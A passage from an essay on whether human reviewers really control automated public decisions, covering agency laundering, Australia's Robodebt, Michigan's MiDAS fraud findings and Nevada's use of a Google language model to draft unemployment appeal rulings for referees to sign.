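| **A human appears to decide** | A judge who sets bail after hearing both sides | A clerk who must repeat the computer's answer |
| **The process looks automatic** | A delivery robot that a distant worker steers | A street lamp on a timer |

They call the top right cell *skeuomorphic humanity*, after the design term for a feature that has lost its function but remains as decoration, such as the shutter sound on a phone camera. Their example is a clerk at a motor vehicle office who refuses a driver's digital insurance card because the rules require paper. The driver argues with her because she is a person and looks as though she might relent, but she has no authority to make an exception. The staff who told Mary Louis that they could not override her screening score were in a similar position, if their employer's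 policy really bound them.

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues identify two harms. The applicant wastes her effort on someone who cannot help, and may not look for a real appeal until it is too late. The public also finds it harder to debate whether a decision should be automated, because it does not appear to be automated already. They allow that a human messenger can still be worthwhile, for example when a hospital has to tell a patient that he is dying. The patient would still need someone with the power to correct the diagnosis if it were wrong.

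Their table is a simplification, as they acknowledge, because people can have more or less influence. An official who may reject any draft but rejects one in 500 belongs somewhere between the two top cells. To place her more precisely, we would need to know how many of the 500 drafts were wrong.

### Agency laundering

The deployer may benefit from this confusion about who decided. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *The Responsibilities of Agents*, define *agency laundering* with five conditions:

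1. Someone is morally responsible for a matter.
2. She gives another person or process a part in causing the result.
3. She presents that person or process as neutral, relevant or reliable.
4. This hides how much she herself caused.
5. As a result, she fails to account properly for what happened.

Their simplest example doesn't involve a computer. The head of a university department wants to abolish a subject but fears the anger of those who teach it. He appoints a committee of people he knows will vote to abolish it, then tells the teachers that the committee decided. If he had appointed the committee because he believed in shared governance, he would have laundered nothing, even if he had correctly guessed the vote, because his account of the decision would have been true.

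Rubel and colleagues think Houston's school district laundered its agency when it used value-added scores to dismiss teachers. The district defended the scores as a reliable measure of students' progress, but that is different from measuring a teacher's contribution to it. Teachers heard that they were ineffective, when the real explanation was that the district had chosen to judge them by a measure that could not show whether they were effective.

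A deployer can also blame the reviewer instead of the machine. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief said the technology had not failed and blamed "a horrible investigation". Green replies that the chief and the vendors had chosen a tool that the chief admitted was wrong 96% of the time. The detective deserved some criticism, but he had not bought the software. Green argues that oversight rules encourage this kind of excuse, because an agency can credit the algorithm for good results and blame the human in charge for bad ones.

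Rubel and colleagues disagree with Green about Eric Loomis's case. Rubel and colleagues think the Wisconsin Supreme Court showed how to avoid agency laundering, since its ruling made clear who was responsible for the sentence. Green thinks the ruling contradicts itself, since a score can improve sentences only if it changes some of them, yet the justices approved its use in Loomis's case because it had not changed his sentence. Both can be right, because a judge can be clearly responsible for a sentence without knowing how much a score influenced her.

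### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme removed the human reviewer from most cases. Before the scheme, when the benefits agency Centrelink found a mismatch between its records and the tax office's, an officer would investigate and could ask the employer for payroll records. This was slow, and staff handled about 20,000 cases a year. After the full launch in 2016, the computer system started about 20,000 a week.

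The new process worked as follows:

1. A computer compared the yearly income in a person's tax record with what she had reported to Centrelink.
2. If the tax figure was higher, she received a letter asking her to confirm or correct it online.
3. If she did not answer, or could not produce payslips, the computer divided the yearly figure evenly across 26 fortnights.
4. It recalculated her benefit for each fortnight and recorded any difference as a debt, often with a 10% penalty.
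5. The government recovered the money from her later benefits or tax refunds, or sent debt collectors.

The fruit picker who earned $26,000 in six months would have had a debt unless she could prove that she earned nothing in the other six. The law required the government to prove that a debt existed, but in practice people like her had to disprove it, sometimes with payslips from several years earlier and from employers that had closed.

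Some people inside the system objected. Government lawyers advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not comply with social security law. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned her superiors in 2017 that the scheme was charging people money they did not owe. The same year Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard appeals, ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt. He had legal authority to cancel debts, but only for people who appealed. The government neither appealed against his decisions nor applied them to anyone else, and because that level of the tribunal did not publish its rulings, other claimants did not know about them.

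The government conceded in the Federal Court in November 2019 that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. In 2020 it promised to repay A$721 million to 373,000 people. When the court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it put the invalid debts at about A$1.76 billion, against about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of that amount. The settlement added A$112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

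The Royal Commission, led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023 and called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that ministers and senior officials had started or continued the scheme despite warnings, and that the proposal to Cabinet had concealed the legal problem. It made 57 recommendations and, in a sealed chapter, referred some individuals for possible civil or criminal action. The scheme's arithmetic did not require artificial intelligence, and the officials who chose it could have stopped using it at any time.

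### Michigan's fraud system

Michigan's unemployment agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The software looked for discrepancies between what claimants and employers had reported. When it found one, it sent the claimant a questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they had intentionally given false information. Claimants had ten days to reply. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that claimants no longer checked because they had gone back to work.

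If the system received no answer, it could find her guilty of fraud by default. She then had to repay the benefits, plus interest and a penalty of up to four times the amount of the benefits. The agency could take the money from her wages and tax refunds. An honest mistake by an employer could turn $3,000 of benefits into a bill for $15,000, before interest, without any official considering whether she had meant to deceive.

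The agency stopped issuing fully automated fraud findings in 2015 and later reviewed them. Of about 22,000 cases that the computer had decided alone, 93% involved no fraud. In about 31,000 other cases, where staff had taken some part, the reported error rate was 44%. The lower rate is some evidence that people helped, although the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases. Staff still approved thousands of false findings. In all, the system wrongly accused roughly 40,000 people.

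By 2017 the state had refunded about $21 million. Claimants who had lost wages and tax refunds sued for damages, and in 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court let their claim proceed. The state settled for $20 million later that year, and a judge gave final approval in 2024, more than eight years after the automated findings stopped. Claimants could appeal throughout, but this was of little use to anyone who learned of the accusation from a reduced paycheck.

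### Nevada's drafts

Nevada's employment department wanted a language model to write rulings on unemployment appeals and a human referee to sign them. In 2024 the department had more than 10,000 outstanding appeals, about 1,500 of them from the pandemic, according to The Nevada Independent. Officials said a ruling that took a referee three hours would take Google's model five minutes.

Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) describes the steps. The department holds the hearing on Zoom and transcribes it. The model compares the transcript with earlier cases and with state and federal law, then recommends a decision. The referee checks the findings and the law. If she disagrees, she revises the document and the department investigates the discrepancy. In its own account, published by NASCIO (2025), an association of state technology chiefs, the state says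 the tool will "empower, not replace" referees.

The project took much longer than planned. In March 2026 The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported that the department still expected to start using the tool "in the coming weeks". In tests on old appeals, the tool had sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and missed some of the hearing documents. The department's director, Christopher Sewell, said his staff had fixed both faults. By then the backlog had subsided, so there was much less reason to hurry. *Wrong answers, faster*, a hostile opinion piece in the same publication by Bryan Driscoll, a human resources consultant, later described the $2.6 million tool as already in use. None of these accounts gives the share of wrong drafts that referees catch, which is the number most relevant to whether they are in control.

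The contract requires the model to be right nine times out of ten, as judged by state workers. At that rate, 1,000 of every 10,000 drafts would be wrong. If workers tend to accept fluent but mistaken drafts, they will miss mistakes in testing as well as in daily work, and the measured accuracy will be too high.

Human review adds 10 to 30 minutes to each case, according to The Nevada Independent. Leaving aside hearings, a referee who needs three hours to write a ruling can finish two or three in an eight-hour day, but she could review and sign 16 to 48 AI drafts in the same time. Once managers expect that pace, a referee who spends three hours on a doubtful case will look slow. Engadget's *Nevada will use Google AI to process a backlog of unemployment cases* reports that Michele Evermore, a former Labor Department official, worried about this pressure to "check a box".

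A mistake the referee misses may be hard to correct later. Elizabeth Carmona, a lawyer with Nevada Legal Services, explained that a district court cannot replace the referee's judgement on questions of fact with its own. If the model misreads the transcript and writes that a claimant resigned when her employer had dismissed her, and the referee signs without noticing, a court may have to defer to the model's finding.

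### What a real review needs

A reviewer needs enough time to examine the case. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim that its software had marked for denial, which is too little time to read a medical file. Cigna disputed the report's description of its process.

The reviewer also needs information that did not come through the program. A referee who ran the hearing can notice when a draft misreports what the claimant said, but one who has only the transcript and the draft is likely to repeat any transcription error.

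A reviewer must have the authority to change the final result, as the housing official did when he cleared Catherine Taylor. She must also be able to use that authority without suffering for it. Nevada's investigation of each disagreement could help engineers find faults, but a referee may feel that her work is being questioned. Signing a decision takes less effort than revising it, and in the experiment by Beck and colleagues, that kind of difference led people to accept more errors.

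| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Nevada's drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time** | Officers no longer investigated most cases | None where the computer decided alone | 10 to 30 minutes a case |
| **Information** | Yearly income, unless the person found payslips | Mismatched records and a questionnaire many people never saw | Transcript, documents and law, plus the hearing if the same referee ran it |
| **Authority to overrule** | Tribunal members had it, for those who appealed | An appeal judge had it, for those who learned in time | The referee may revise any draft |
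| **No penalty for disagreeing** | Managers did not act on staff warnings | Did not arise where no official decided | Uncertain, since each disagreement leads to an investigation |

An agency could test its referees by mixing drafts with known errors in with the real ones and counting how many they catch, removing those drafts before they reach a claimant. This would be a better test than counting how often reviewers disagree with the algorithm. Some regulators have suggested that constant agreement means nobody is really reviewing, but Green objects that if officials have to overrule an algorithm often, the agency should improve it or stop using it. An agency could also ask each referee to record a provisional decision before she sees the draft. Green reports that this kind of step can improve people's use of algorithms, though it would take up some of the time Nevada hoped to save.

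His larger proposal would require an agency to justify an algorithm in a public report before adopting it. As part of that process, the agency would have to test human oversight of the algorithm, first with volunteers and then with the officials who would do the job. He would forbid some uses no matter how accurate the software was. After adoption, the agency would keep records of how staff used the tool. A city council could approve or reject the report in an open meeting, as the council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, already does for surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could invite written comments and would have to answer them.

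Testing whether reviewers notice planted errors would take time and money, and people waiting in a backlog would bear some of the harm from delay. A small county may also lack the staff to run such a test. But the Nevada department spent well over a year testing its model on old appeals, and testing its referees too would have added little to that work. The published accounts describe tests only of the drafts. If Michigan had tried MiDAS on a few hundred old cases and asked investigators to check the results, an error rate near 93% would have been hard to miss.

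### The case for keeping the reviewer

Defenders of human review can accept most of this evidence and still want a person to sign the ruling. Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, discusses Nevada's plan and argues that a ruling should come from someone who has thought about the case. A precedent for his argument is *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about land that First Nations women considered sacred. A minister had relied on a summary of what people had written to him, and the court held that he had to know what the submissions said and form his own view of them. A referee who reads only the model's summary of a hearing has arguably failed in the same way.

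He does not demand this for every decision. A driver caught on video running a red light needs little explanation, and a computer can handle an application for a fishing licence as long as the applicant can soon reach a person. For other decisions he wants courts to ask whether the official really considered the case, though he admits that this is hard to establish afterwards. He notes that British and Australian judges can strike down a decision because an official gave up her own discretion, but that American law has no such doctrine.

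A reviewer also gives people someone to appeal to. California's new law on automated dismissals requires an employer that relied primarily on software to tell the worker how to contact a human about the decision, according to The National Law Review's *US Employers Face Evolving State Obligations for Human Resources AI / ADMT Use*. That person may learn that the worker was in hospital on the days the software recorded as absences. An official who sees many such cases can notice a pattern and report it, as Colleen Taylor did. The number of errors reviewers correct doesn't measure this benefit.

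A reviewer also gives people someone to hold responsible. Green's warning about scapegoats is a serious objection, because the person nearest the decision often has the least power over the system. Dividing the responsibility can meet this objection. A referee should answer for whether she examined the case, and the head of the department for whether the referee had the time and information to do so. In the Detroit arrest, the detective would have answered for the investigation and the chief for the tool.

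These benefits depend on the referee actually reviewing the case. If she signs a draft without reading it, the claimant can appeal to her, but she has no reasoning of her own to explain, and a court will still defer to the ruling she signed. The claimant would be better off with an openly automated ruling that courts didn't have to defer to. Nevada's legislature could address this by letting courts reconsider the facts whenever a model wrote the draft, unless the department can show that the referee examined the evidence herself.
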